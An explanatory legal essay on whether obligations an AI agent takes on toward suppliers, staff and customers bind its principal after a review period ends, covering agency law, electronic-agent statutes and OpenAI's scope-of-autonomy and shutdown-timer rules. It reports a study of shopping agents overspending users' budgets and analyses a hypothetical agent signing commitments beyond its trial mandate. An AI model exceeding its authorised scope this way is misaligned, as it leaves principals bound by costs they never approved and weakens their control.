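# Obligations to third parties that an AI agent takes on and that outlast its review period

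## An agent's mandate, its review dates and the people it deals with

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as ordering stock, sending email or signing contracts, without asking for approval at each step. The person or organisation it acts for is the principal. A third party is anyone else who deals with the agent, such as a supplier, job applicant or customer. When an agent orders goods or makes a promise in its principal's name, the principal may then have an obligation to a third party. Some of these obligations run for years and can easily outlast the agent.

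"Agent" describes what the software does, not its legal status. Whether an act by the software binds the principal depends on the software's actual or apparent authority, which is roughly the permission the principal gave it or seemed to a third party to have given it.

The principal gives the agent a mandate, meaning a task and the powers to carry it out, either for a set time or until the principal withdraws them. A careful principal also sets review dates, when it looks at how the agent has done and decides whether to renew, change or end the mandate. The time between two review dates is the review period. A principal who is unsure about an agent can try it for a month, read the records and stop if the results are poor. The principal's risk may continue after that month, however, because the agent's obligations to third parties can outlast the review period.

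Ending an agent's mandate stops it from making new contracts but doesn't cancel the ones it has already made. When the principal switches off the software and withdraws its passwords and payment cards, the agent can place no more orders, but those it placed last week still stand. Those contracts are between the supplier and the principal, and the agent was never a party to them. The same applies to contracts made by human staff. If a property manager signs a three-year lease with a tenant in May and quits in June, the tenant can stay. A review date limits how long an agent may act but not how long the results may last, so an agent with one day left on its mandate can still sign a ten-year contract.

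### A shop under a 30-day review

Suppose the owner of a small shop lets an agent run it, with a review every 30 days. On day 20 the agent signs a 24-month contract for supplies at $1,000 a month, with deliveries starting on day 30. The same day it hires a shop assistant on a 12-month contract at $4,000 a month, publishes a lifetime repair guarantee for the shop's customers, and promises a school that the shop will sponsor it next year. On day 30 the owner considers ending the mandate. Assume for now that all four acts bind the shop.

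At face value, the supply contract comes to $24,000 and the wages to $48,000, so the agent has committed the shop to $72,000 of spending during a trial that the owner meant to last a month. The guarantee and the sponsorship have no fixed cost. The guarantee has no end date, and its cost depends on how many customers bring back something broken, while the sponsorship will cost whatever the shop and the school agree on. The shop gets goods to sell and a year of someone's work in return for the $72,000, so that sum isn't a loss. The owner may also be able to leave the supply contract for much less than the remaining payments.

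The timing is still awkward for the owner. On day 30 the first delivery is only just due, and the other three commitments are ten days old. The owner has to decide about the agent then, but will only learn over the following months whether the commitments were wise.

Nothing in the story shows that the agent did badly, either. A two-year term may have secured a better price, and a good worker may have turned down anything shorter than a year. An owner running the shop in person might have done all four things. But this owner set a 30-day review so that they could stop after 30 days, and on day 30 they can stop only part of what the agent started. If the owner stops the agent, somebody still has to take in the deliveries, supervise the new employee and arrange the repairs.

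### Obligations, sunk costs and irreversible acts

On day 30, the owner will find several kinds of entry in the agent's records that are easy to confuse. An obligation is something the shop owes to somebody, such as the $1,000 it owes the supplier for next month's delivery. A sunk cost is money already spent. If the agent spent $600 on leaflets in its first week, the owner cannot recover that money by ending or renewing the mandate, so it should not affect the decision (though the sales from the leaflets are some evidence of how good the agent is). Next month's $1,000 matters to the owner's planning because the owner may still be able to cancel or renegotiate the supply contract, or resell the goods. Each payment turns part of the obligation into a sunk cost. After six deliveries, the shop will have spent $6,000 and will have $18,000 still to pay if the contract runs its full term.

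An irreversible act may leave the shop owing nothing. If the agent deletes the shop's old sales records and there is no backup, the shop is permanently worse off but owes nobody anything new, unless someone else had a right to those records. Obligations that can be undone are just as common. A supply contract that the shop could cancel free of charge on a week's notice would be a real obligation, but the owner could end it in a week.

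One act can belong under more than one of these headings. The agent cannot unsend its letter to the school, the shop may owe the school a sponsorship, and the postage is spent. We separate the headings because they call for different precautions. A backup protects the shop if the agent deletes a file, but if the agent signs a contract, the shop needs a different protection, such as a cancellation clause.

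### OpenAI's rule on scope and time

At least one AI developer has a written review rule for agents. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes how it wants its models to behave in a document called the Model Spec. The version dated 27 October 2025 required models to act only within a "scope of autonomy" that the model and its user both understand (OpenAI, 2025). It calls the AI agent the "assistant" and the principal the "user" or the "developer" (a customer who builds products on OpenAI's models).

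The rule was about six weeks old at the time. OpenAI had added it on 12 September 2025, after releasing an agent product, and its *Model Release Notes* liken the assistant to a consultant working for a client under a written scope of work. An assistant is little help if the user has to approve every step of a long task, and a user who has to approve trivial steps soon approves everything by habit. But an assistant with no limits may produce serious misunderstandings. Under the rule, the user and the assistant therefore settle the limits beforehand: which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects the user will accept (time, money, access to data), and when the assistant must stop and ask. The design of a product can fix these limits for every user, or the assistant can negotiate them for a single task.

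Once the limits of its scope are fixed, the assistant must keep to them even when exceeding them seems to be in the user's best interest. If the job needs a wider scope, the assistant must ask for one. Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the assistant stops acting until the user confirms a new scope.

The timer is stricter than an ordinary review date. If the shop's owner forgets about day 30, an agent whose mandate runs until withdrawn will carry on, whereas an agent on a timer will stop. Stopping by default is the safer way to limit what the agent does next. But it doesn't change the four commitments from day 20, and if nobody notices that the agent has stopped, it could even make matters worse, because deliveries would arrive with nobody in charge of them.

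The Model Spec sets a target for how models should behave, and a principal should not read it as a description of how a given model will act. OpenAI states in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it is not claiming its models already behave this way perfectly. It also lists respect for scopes of autonomy among the dispositions that will matter more as systems become more autonomous.

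OpenAI has revised the text several times since. Its notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to the scope rule. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revised text arranges the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. But he found that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects from the "root" level, which users cannot override, to a level where they can override it explicitly. He also found a new section requiring the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and a new warning against getting round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. These additions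 make an agent more likely to stop when its principal tells it to, but the shop's contracts would remain after it stopped.

OpenAI's example of a negotiated scope, in the October 2025 version, includes commitments that outlast the assistant's time limit. A user asks for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March. Before booking, the assistant confirms the terms: flights from San Francisco, three nights near Canary Wharf, local transport, a total budget of $4,000, and all reservations complete within 24 hours. The 24-hour limit applies only to making the reservations. If the user asks in February, the flights and hotel stay fall weeks after that limit, and the user needs the reservations to remain valid until then. A flat ban on obligations that outlast the timer would therefore rule out much ordinary, useful business. Unlike the shop's owner, the traveller knows before agreeing how far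 ahead the assistant will commit, because the dates of the trip are part of the scope.

Two other parts of the October 2025 text come close to the shop's problem. The first requires an assistant that delegates work to make sure that sub-agents and third parties keep to the same scope and respect later changes, including requests to stop work. The shop's new employee might count as such a third party, though a wholesaler who sells the shop goods on ordinary terms probably would not. A request to stop work also does not settle who pays for the rest of the term. The employee may stop on day 30 and still expect eleven more months of wages.

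OpenAI went further in its rule on side effects, which asked its models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and to avoid "unexpected, durable negative outcomes". Before an irreversible step, the assistant should prepare for the possibility of being shut down halfway, for example by making a backup or by recording what it has done and how to undo it. An agent that followed this advice would probably hesitate before signing a 24-month contract, and would at least leave the owner a list of what it had signed. The advice also ranks actions that the assistant can easily reverse itself above those that the user would have to reverse. That preference is sensible while the assistant is running, but much less useful if the assistant is stopped on a review date, because it can then no longer reverse anything.

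Neither part sets a maximum length for a commitment. OpenAI suggests that a platform could store the scope in a record in order to check and enforce it, but that record doesn't set a maximum length either. The sample record has five fields, which OpenAI names but doesn't define. The names are clear enough to try applying them to the shop's supply contract.

| Field | What the name suggests it limits | Effect on the 24-month supply contract |
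|---|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Which tools the agent may use | None, if the agent may use email or a signing service |
| latest_time | When the agent must stop acting | None: the agent signed on day 20, ten days early |
| max_cost | How much the agent may spend | Depends on whether the cap applies to $1,000 or to $24,000 |
| tool_constraints | How the agent may use each tool | None, unless the owner thought to restrict signing |
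| additional_details | Anything the owner cares to write | Whatever the owner wrote |

The spending cap is the most promising of the five, but its effect depends on what counts toward it. Suppose the owner sets it at $5,000. If the cap applies to the full price of everything the agent signs, the supply contract is almost five times the cap and the agent has to ask first. If it applies only to money that leaves the account before day 30, the supply contract is well under the cap, and so is the employee's contract, even with the first month's wages already paid. A payment system that checks each charge as it arrives would count the second way. The guarantee would probably be allowed under either method, because it has no price on the day the agent publishes it.

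None of the five fields expressly limits how long an obligation to an outsider may last. An owner could use the free-text field to set such a limit, for example by telling the agent to ask before signing anything that runs past the next review date. But the owner has to think of this unprompted, and the supplier dealing with the agent will normally never see the record.

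## When an AI agent's act binds its principal

The sums in the shop's example are correct only if all four of the agent's acts bind the shop. It isn't obvious that the 24-month supply contract does, because the owner never saw it and might have refused it. If a human manager had signed it, a US court would apply the law of agency, the judge-made rules on when one person's acts count as another's. Judges often take those rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so.

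Software isn't a person, so the definition, read literally, excludes AI agents. Lawyers disagree about how much this matters, and their disagreement is easier to follow once the rules for human agents are clear. This section therefore assumes for now that the shop's agent counts as an agent in law.

### Actual authority

An agent has actual authority for an act if, when it acts, it "reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's manifestations to the agent", that the principal wants the act done. A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that conveys a wish, such as written instructions, a passing remark or a habit of paying certain bills without complaint. Because the test looks at what the agent reasonably believed when it acted, a good or bad outcome doesn't change whether it had authority.

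The owner gives express authority by naming the act, for instance by telling the agent to find a supplier and sign a two-year contract. Few owners are so specific. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) explains that an agent also has implied authority for acts that are necessary or incidental to what the principal wants to achieve. For example, an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf.

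In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) give an example in which the agent's authority is less certain. At 3 p.m. a manager hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m., then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do so, given the urgency and the lack of directions. A principal who gives few directions may regret it later but has to accept whatever the agent reasonably did.

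The shop's agent surely has authority to buy stock, since a shop needs suppliers, but that authority doesn't necessarily extend to every term a supplier proposes. In one of Open Casebook's exercises, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books, and Adam may sign a purchase agreement for them. The seller, who bullied Paul at school, adds a clause sending Paul's claims over the bullying to arbitration, and Adam has no authority to agree to that clause. The exercise follows *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), in which a tax and estate lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form, and the court held that the lawyer lacked authority to do so.

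So a contract of the right kind can still fail because of one term. The length of a supply contract is much more central to the deal than a clause about old grudges, so the comparison is limited. Still, the seller in the exercise can't enforce the agreement against Paul at all, with or without the clause. Likewise, if the shop's agent lacked authority to sign for two years, the owner can't expect to remove that term and keep the price that came with it.

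### The argument from the review date

There is a case for saying that the agent never had actual authority for the two-year term. The case is an inference from the definitions above and not a rule of the Restatement. It runs as follows:

1. An owner who sets a 30-day review wants to be free to stop after 30 days.
2. The agent knows this, because the review date is part of its mandate.
3. A contract that commits the shop to $1,000 a month for two years takes away much of that freedom.
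4. So, unless the owner has told it otherwise, the agent can't reasonably believe that the owner wants such a contract, and it has no actual authority to sign one.

The Restatement gives this some support. An agent has to read its instructions as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances it has notice of and its duty of loyalty to the principal. A review date is one of those circumstances. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that an agent must sometimes go back to the principal and ask, but notes that delegating is worth less to a principal who has to keep answering questions. Here, though, the agent has only one question, and software can ask it at any hour. A guess is hard to defend as reasonable when a one-line message could settle a doubt about $24,000.

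Human managers often take on obligations that outlast their review period. A restaurant manager may go over the figures with the owner every month and still sign a year's contract for laundry, and nobody thinks the monthly meeting takes away the power to do so. The law also considers custom. Desai and Riedl cite *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), in which a federal court in Texas held that authority to do something includes whatever is "proper, usual, and necessary" for doing it. Authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant therefore covered their housing and transport. If small shops usually buy supplies on annual contracts, authority to run one may well include signing such contracts.

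This objection counts against the first step. An owner may hold reviews to decide who runs the shop, without meaning to reduce what it buys. If the shop will need paper bags for the next two years whoever is in charge, a two-year contract for bags leaves the owner free to dismiss the agent. A monthly meeting with an established manager is normally this kind of review, but a trial is different. An owner who tells the agent "let's try this for 30 days" conveys that the whole arrangement may be temporary, and perhaps that they don't yet trust the agent's judgement. A human manager in their first month on probation would probably check with the owner before signing any two-year contract.

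The third step also fails for some contracts. If the shop can cancel on a month's notice, the owner has lost very little freedom. A strict version of the argument would also rule out ordinary purchases, since on day 29 the agent couldn't even order next week's bread. The argument works better as a matter of degree. The agent's belief becomes harder to defend the further an obligation runs past the review, the more it costs to leave, and the less the shop needs a commitment of that length. The agent can defend an order for next month's stock, but almost certainly not a ten-year contract signed on the last day of a trial. For the 24-month contract, the answer depends largely on what the owner said when setting the review and on what is usual for such supplies. The argument probably succeeds if the owner announced a trial and shorter contracts were available at a similar price, but it probably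 fails if the agent has been running the shop for a year and the reviews have become routine.

The Restatement's requirement that the agent hold a belief is hard to apply to software. Kolt points out that researchers still can't reliably establish what an AI agent "knows". A court could avoid this difficulty by asking what a reasonable person with the same instructions would have believed.

### What the supplier may reasonably believe

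The owner could win this argument and still have to honour the contract. An agent without actual authority can bind its principal through apparent authority, which exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal's words or conduct. Suppose the owner gave the agent the shop's email address and payment account, and has paid for everything it ordered so far. A supplier would naturally conclude that the agent buys for the shop. The 30-day review doesn't make that belief unreasonable, because the supplier had no way of knowing about this limit.

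An agent has apparent authority only if the third party's belief in that authority comes from something the principal said or did. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, give the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may sign for new products. Under the Restatement's definition, the distributor can rely on the fact that the bar made her its manager, but not on her own account of her powers. Likewise, a third party can't rely on an AI agent's own statement in an email that it is "fully authorised to sign".

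Technical checks give a supplier only limited help in judging whether an agent can bind its principal. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current protocols for communication between agents can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acts or whether someone validly granted that authority. If the agent logs in with the right password, the supplier learns that the owner gave it access to the account, but not whether the owner would agree to a two-year contract.

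An unusually long term can make it unreasonable for the supplier to believe that the agent has authority. The Restatement doesn't set a number of months after which a supplier must ask, so it depends on what a sensible supplier would find odd. If most of its small customers sign for two years, a two-year order isn't unusual. If it normally sells from month to month and the agent volunteers for 24 months without asking for a discount, the supplier has some reason to contact the owner. It has a much stronger reason if the agent has mentioned that it is on trial. A contract worth more than the shop could plausibly earn should also worry any supplier. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin recounts an extreme case in which a user talked a General Motors dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a new car for a dollar, which nobody could reasonably believe the dealer had authorised.

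A salesperson on commission may prefer not to ask. But if the circumstances called for a question, the supplier can't rely on apparent authority, and the owner can then argue from the review date.

### Whether agency law applies to software

All of this assumes that software can be an agent in law, but the traditional view is that it can't. Kleinberger (2011), in a US textbook, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary.

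Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter (the scholar responsible for the drafting) of the Restatement (Third), takes the same view of today's AI agents in her 2026 article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. Mik reports in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) that DeMott considers an AI agent an instrumentality that a developer makes and a user deploys, and the legal agent of neither. Agency is a relationship of consent between two persons, in which the agent owes the principal loyalty. A legal agent is also liable for losses it causes, so it needs its own assets. Software can't consent and has no money, however autonomous it becomes.

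DeMott nevertheless argues that apparent authority could supply "anchor points for liability" when a business presents such a tool to outsiders as acting for it. Outsiders can't see the tool's instructions or tell whether it is working properly, so the business shouldn't be able to escape liability by pointing out that it never told the tool to do what it did.

Mik agrees with most of this but doubts that apparent authority is needed, because if the AI agent is a tool, its user is liable without that doctrine. Mik also doubts that the doctrine fits how people deal with such systems, since it assumes that the third party sees the agent and the principal as separate. Few customers would distinguish Amazon from a shopping bot on Amazon's website, and a Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's site. People are even less likely to see an agent as a separate party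 if they can't see it working or if it deals only with another AI agent.

How outsiders see the agent surely varies with the setting. A supplier who gets emails signed "purchasing agent for the shop" may well picture someone other than the owner, with limited powers. Mik is right that if the agent is a tool, a supplier doesn't need apparent authority to hold the owner liable, because the contract is simply the owner's, as if the owner had sent it by fax. But a tool has no authority to exceed, so the owner can no longer argue in defence that the review date limited the agent's authority. An owner who told the agent never to sign anything longer than 30 days would be in much the same position towards the supplier as one who set no limit. Owners who want the protection of a trial period therefore have reason to hope that courts apply at least agency law's limits on authority to AI agents.

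Several scholars want to make more use of agency law. Kolt applies it, together with the economics of delegation, to identify where AI agents are likely to fail their users, for example by withholding information or misreading vague instructions. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, finds the existing tools of agency law inadequate for AI agents but would adapt them. *The Phantom Agent* proposes that courts treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" and attribute their conduct to human principals. Gilbert + Tobin describe a similar proposal by Lauren Scholz, which would treat an algorithm as a "constructive agent", with no legal personality, when determining what the company behind it owes.

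Desai and Riedl are closer to DeMott than the title of their article suggests. They call AI agents tools and argue against applying agency law to them directly. Instead, they use agency law as a list of harms that the software's designers should prevent. Designers could, for instance, build limits on an agent's authority into the interfaces through which it reaches other systems. For the shop, such a limit might stop the agent from signing a 24-month contract, but it would not help once the agent had signed one.

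Another theory, which Gilbert + Tobin attribute to a scholar named Oliver, would leave the owner worse off. Under it, anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts has made an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program offers. Courts would no longer have to work out what a program intended. But most owners who deploy an agent for a 30-day trial would be surprised to learn that they had offered to enter contracts of any length.

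The transaction may also involve a human or corporate agent. Stern and Greenwood point out that the company providing an AI agent as a service might be the customer's legal agent, depending on the terms of service and on how the customer set up the software. Such a company is a legal person with assets, so the shop's owner could sue it if it exceeded its authority.

### Statutes on electronic agents

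Legislators have mostly avoided that debate and addressed a narrower worry, that a contract might be invalid because no human reviewed it. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without an individual's review at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers the definition broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the Act, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

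Most US states have a similar law based on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute whose Section 14 covers automated transactions. Under Ohio's version, which the legal database Trellis reproduces, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or read the terms, and an electronic agent can also form one with a human. The shop's owner therefore can't get out of the supply contract merely by showing that nobody at the shop read it. But E-SIGN still requires a court to decide, under other law, whether the agent's action is attributable to the owner. Calling software an "electronic agent" also doesn't make it an agent in the Restatement's sense.

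The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 for states to enact if they wish. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated action to someone. Otherwise, the action counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. In its guide, UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own and lists factors that may help identify the user: who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefits from the action, the contract's purpose, and trade custom. These probably all point to the shop's owner. UNCITRAL also says that the rule isn't meant to displace the law of agency, so it doesn't settle the dispute between DeMott and the others.

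Article 8, an optional part of the Model Law, comes close to addressing when a supplier should ask. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the supplier could not rely on the agent's action if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the owner didn't expect it. This protects an owner whose software counts as a tool in roughly the way that limits on authority protect the principal of a human agent.

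The fit isn't exact, because expecting an act differs from authorising it. Gilbert + Tobin describe a study in which shopping agents paid well over the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time, and nearly 20% of the time when the budget was mid-range. Newer models may do better, but as more people learn that agents overstep their limits, it becomes harder for an owner to claim that a particular overrun was beyond reasonable expectation. An owner who had forbidden long contracts could then fail under article 8, even though the agent plainly had no actual authority to sign one.

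The parties can avoid some of this doubt by agreeing on the rules in advance. The European Law Institute has been working with UNCITRAL on standard terms for businesses that contract through automated systems. The draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), dates from May, when the Institute had not yet approved it.

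Courts have added little so far, and Baker McKenzie notes that few US decisions mention AI agents explicitly. According to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled in September 2026 that the person who directs an AI agent is responsible when it enters a password-protected website. That agrees with UNCITRAL's rule on attribution, but a user can be responsible for sending software to a website without owing money on every contract it accepts there. California has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. The law concerns claims for harm, but it gives little support to an owner who tries to avoid a supply contract by blaming the software.

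### Whose knowledge counts

Whether the supplier should have asked depends on what it knew, but it may have left the whole negotiation to its own AI agent. The leading case on this kind of problem is Singapore's *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program. When a fault cut the exchange off from outside price data, B2C2's program used a price that its programmer had set for such an event. The fault also triggered forced sales from other customers' accounts at the best price on the exchange, which was now B2C2's. The trades were at about 250 times the market rate, in B2C2's favour. Quoine cancelled them, and B2C2 sued.

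Quoine relied unsuccessfully on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a contract can fail if one side was wrong about a fundamental term and the other side knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that the programs had formed contracts as soon as one accepted the other's offer, although nobody on either side knew of the trades or their terms. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so the court assessed knowledge of the mistake by looking at what the programmers knew. It counted their knowledge from the time of programming until the contract was formed, because otherwise somebody could discover an error, leave the program running to exploit it and plead ignorance.

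It isn't clear who the programmer of the shop's agent would be. The engineers who trained the model have never heard of the shop, and the owner wrote the instructions but not the model. The model may also respond differently to the same message on different days, so nobody can trace its output back to a human decision as the court did. But the court also mentioned the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", a description that fits the owner quite well. UNCITRAL considered a rule on state of mind for its Model Law but left the matter to judges.

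Suppose the shop's agent mentions its 30-day trial in a message to the supplier's agent, and no human at the supplier reads the message. Whether the supplier knew of the trial, and so had a strong reason to check with the owner, depends on whether its software's information counts as its own. DeMott warns that treating AI agents as legal agents would attribute such information to principals on a large scale, because agency law charges principals with material facts that their agents know. Mik urges caution because knowledge in the weights of a neural network is hard to extract, though this is much less of a problem for a message in the supplier's inbox.

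*Quoine* also shows how hard it may be for the owner to get out of the contract if the agent is a tool and the owner has to plead mistake. Under Singapore's common law, the other side must have actually known of the mistake. Judges can also give relief in equity, a more flexible set of rules, if the other side merely should have known, but only if it also behaved unconscionably. Apparent authority fails more easily, because the supplier's belief in the agent's authority only has to be unreasonable. If the supplier should have been suspicious but wasn't, and did nothing unconscionable, the owner might therefore owe nothing under agency law but still owe the full $24,000 under the law of mistake.

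### Ratification at the review

A principal with a good defence on day 30 can still lose it by ratifying the agent's unauthorised act, that is, by accepting it afterwards in words or conduct. The act then has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised all along. Stern and Greenwood mention that a court might look at whether the customer of an AI agent's provider ratified the agent's act.

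The shop's first delivery is due on the day of the review. The owner reads the agent's records, finds the 24-month contract, and is annoyed. But the shelves are half empty, so the owner takes in the goods, sells them and pays the invoice, and does the same for the next two months. By then the supplier can fairly assume that the owner has accepted the contract. If the owner tries to leave in month four, arguing that the agent had no authority, a court may well find that the owner has ratified the contract.

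Ratification generally requires knowledge of the important facts. An owner who takes the first delivery believing it is a one-off order hasn't agreed to 23 more. Reading the records carefully during the review therefore has a drawback, because it gives the owner the knowledge that makes ratification possible. But an owner who doesn't read them may still be bound, because the supplier may be able to rely on apparent authority, and a court may have little sympathy for an owner who suspected something and chose not to look.

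The owner cannot ratify only the convenient half of a contract, for example by accepting the two-year discount while committing to only three months. An owner who wants the goods but not the long term should write to the supplier before using the first delivery, say that the agent had no authority to sign for 24 months, and offer to buy from month to month. The supplier may refuse, and the shop would normally have to pay for anything it has already used, but the owner would keep the defence that the agent lacked authority.

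If courts treat the agent as a tool, the owner has nothing to ratify, because the contract was the owner's from the start. Taking the deliveries would still weaken any claim by the owner that the contract was a mistake, and might amount to a fresh agreement on the same terms.

The owner's silence can also affect what the agent may do in the next period, because actual authority depends on what the principal has conveyed, including by conduct. If the owner reads the list of contracts and renews the mandate without comment, the agent has some evidence that two-year terms are acceptable and could more reasonably sign another two-year contract. An owner who keeps this contract but wants no more like it should tell the agent so when renewing the mandate.

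## What survives the end of the agent's authority

If the shop's owner reads the records on day 30 and ends the agent's mandate, the shop still owes whatever the agent validly agreed to before then. It may also end up owing more, because suppliers who don't know the mandate has ended may keep dealing with the agent. This again assumes, for now, that the software counts as an agent in law.

### Contracts made before the end

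If the agent had authority when it signed the supply contract on day 20, revoking that authority on day 30 only withdraws the owner's permission for the agent to act. The supplier's right to payment comes from the contract, and the owner can't cancel that right by revoking the agent's authority. Otherwise any business could escape a bad bargain by dismissing the person who made it.

The UK Supreme Court case *Bailey and another v Angove's PTY Limited* (2016) shows the difference between ending an agent's authority and undoing the sales it has already made. Angove's, an Australian winemaker, used an English company, D&D Wines, to sell its wine to British retailers. D&D became insolvent in April 2012, when two retailers still owed A$874,928.81 for wine D&D had sold them. Angove's promptly gave notice ending D&D's authority to collect the money, and the court held that the notice took effect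 at once. The sales stood, so the retailers still had to pay. D&D also kept its right to commission, which it had earned when it made each sale.

### How actual authority ends

Section 3.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement lists six ways actual authority can end. Three concern the death, dissolution or incapacity of the agent or the principal, and a fourth covers events specified by statute. The other two, which matter most at a review, are that the mandate runs out or that one side ends it.

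Under section 3.09, if the owner and the agent agreed on 30 days, the agent's authority ends on day 30 without further notice. It ends sooner if the agent should reasonably conclude from events that the owner would no longer consent to its actions. An agent that reads in the shop's email that the owner has sold the business should stop buying stock, even if nobody has told it to.

If the mandate has no end date, the owner has to revoke it. Under section 3.10 they can revoke it at any time, even if they promised not to, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. English law also lets a principal revoke despite such a promise, but the UK Supreme Court notes that the agent can claim damages. An AI agent can't claim damages, though a provider that sold the shop a year's subscription may still expect its fee.

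The notice rule leaves a short gap. Suppose the owner types "stop" at 9:00, but the agent is busy with a long task and doesn't check its messages until 9:10. If it signs a contract at 9:05, it probably still has actual authority to do so. A mandate that ends at a fixed time has no such gap, which is a legal advantage of the shutdown timer in OpenAI's Model Spec.

The gap could be much longer if the owner dies. Under section 3.07, an owner's death ends the agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it or, as against a third party, when that party has notice. Williston's *The Law Of Contracts*, an older American treatise, describes a harsher rule, under which death ended the authority even if neither the agent nor the person dealing with it knew. Software could keep ordering stock for weeks after a sole trader dies, so the choice of rule could decide who pays for a lot of it.

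### Apparent authority after the end

The end of actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority. Under section 3.11, this lingering apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. A supplier that has filled the agent's orders for months can therefore usually rely on the next one, unless it has learned that the agent's mandate is over or has seen something that should make it ask.

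The rule is old. Kixmiller and Spencer's *Business Law* describes a Chicago case in which Mannia was buying a plot of land by instalments. The seller's estate agents dismissed their collector, Liebner, around 1 September 1891, but told nobody, and people still saw him around the office. On 23 September Mannia paid him $200. The seller argued that the payment didn't count and tried to forfeit the contract, but the court held that Mannia had paid and was entitled to the land. The rule covers only acts within the agent's former authority. For example, a supplier used to weekly bread orders couldn't rely on it if the agent ordered an oven.

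Apparent authority may continue even after a third party has seen some sign that the agent's position has changed. In *Sherman, Taff and Bangert, P.C. v. Clark Equipment Company* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 2004), Clark's in-house lawyer David Field had for years assigned its forklift lawsuits to the same outside lawyer, Wayne Taff. In 1992 Clark moved its forklift business into a subsidiary, and Field went with it. Taff noticed a new name on Field's letterhead but thought it was a division of Clark. The court held that Clark had a duty to tell people who had dealt with Field that he no longer acted for it. Because Clark hadn't told Taff, it had to pay his firm more than $96,000 in fees and interest for three cases that Field assigned after the move. A New York appeals court likewise enforced a land sale contract that a company's former president had signed, according to the Commercial Division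 Blog (2014).

The result was less certain in the Delaware Superior Court's *Jack J. Morris Associates v. Mispillion Street Partners, LLC* (2008). Mispillion planned to build homes beside a river, and Charles Burton was one of its two general managers. On 19 July 2005 an amendment to the company's operating agreement removed him as a manager. Burton said the change was meant to help the company get a bank loan. Two days later he signed an agreement with a marketing firm, Jack J. Morris Associates. The firm produced a logo, brochures and a website, and Mispillion paid the firm's bills for September and October. When the payments stopped, the firm sued for $115,506.30.

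The firm asked for judgment without a trial, and the judge refused. Burton testified that he had kept running the project day to day with the other members' knowledge, and had billed the company $7,500 a month. The other general manager, Donald Lockwood, testified that he hadn't heard of the marketing agreement until the lawsuit, but acknowledged that Burton was still the manager in practice. The judge left a jury to decide whether Burton reasonably believed he still had authority and, if not, whether he had apparent authority. His formal removal two days before the signature therefore didn't settle even whether he had actual authority. Mispillion's payments might also have ratified the agreement, although the judge doesn't discuss that.

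An owner who ends the mandate on a settings page, but leaves the agent running and pays for what it orders, can face the same dispute. Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, a person who knows that others wrongly believe a transaction is on their account must also take reasonable steps to correct them, or risk liability to anyone who justifiably changes position because of the mistake. An owner who discovers on day 40 that a copy of the agent is still booking deliveries should therefore tell the haulier at once.

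### The German rules

Sections 170 to 173 of the German Civil Code, available in English as LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*, protect third parties in much the same way, but when the authority ends depends on how the owner announced it. If the owner granted the authority by a declaration to the supplier, it continues towards that supplier until the owner notifies the supplier that it has ended. If the owner gave the agent authority and then announced this to the supplier or the public, the owner has to revoke the announcement in the same way. If the agent showed the supplier a letter of authorisation, the authority lasts until the agent returns the letter or the owner declares it invalid. A public declaration of invalidity takes effect one month after it last appears.

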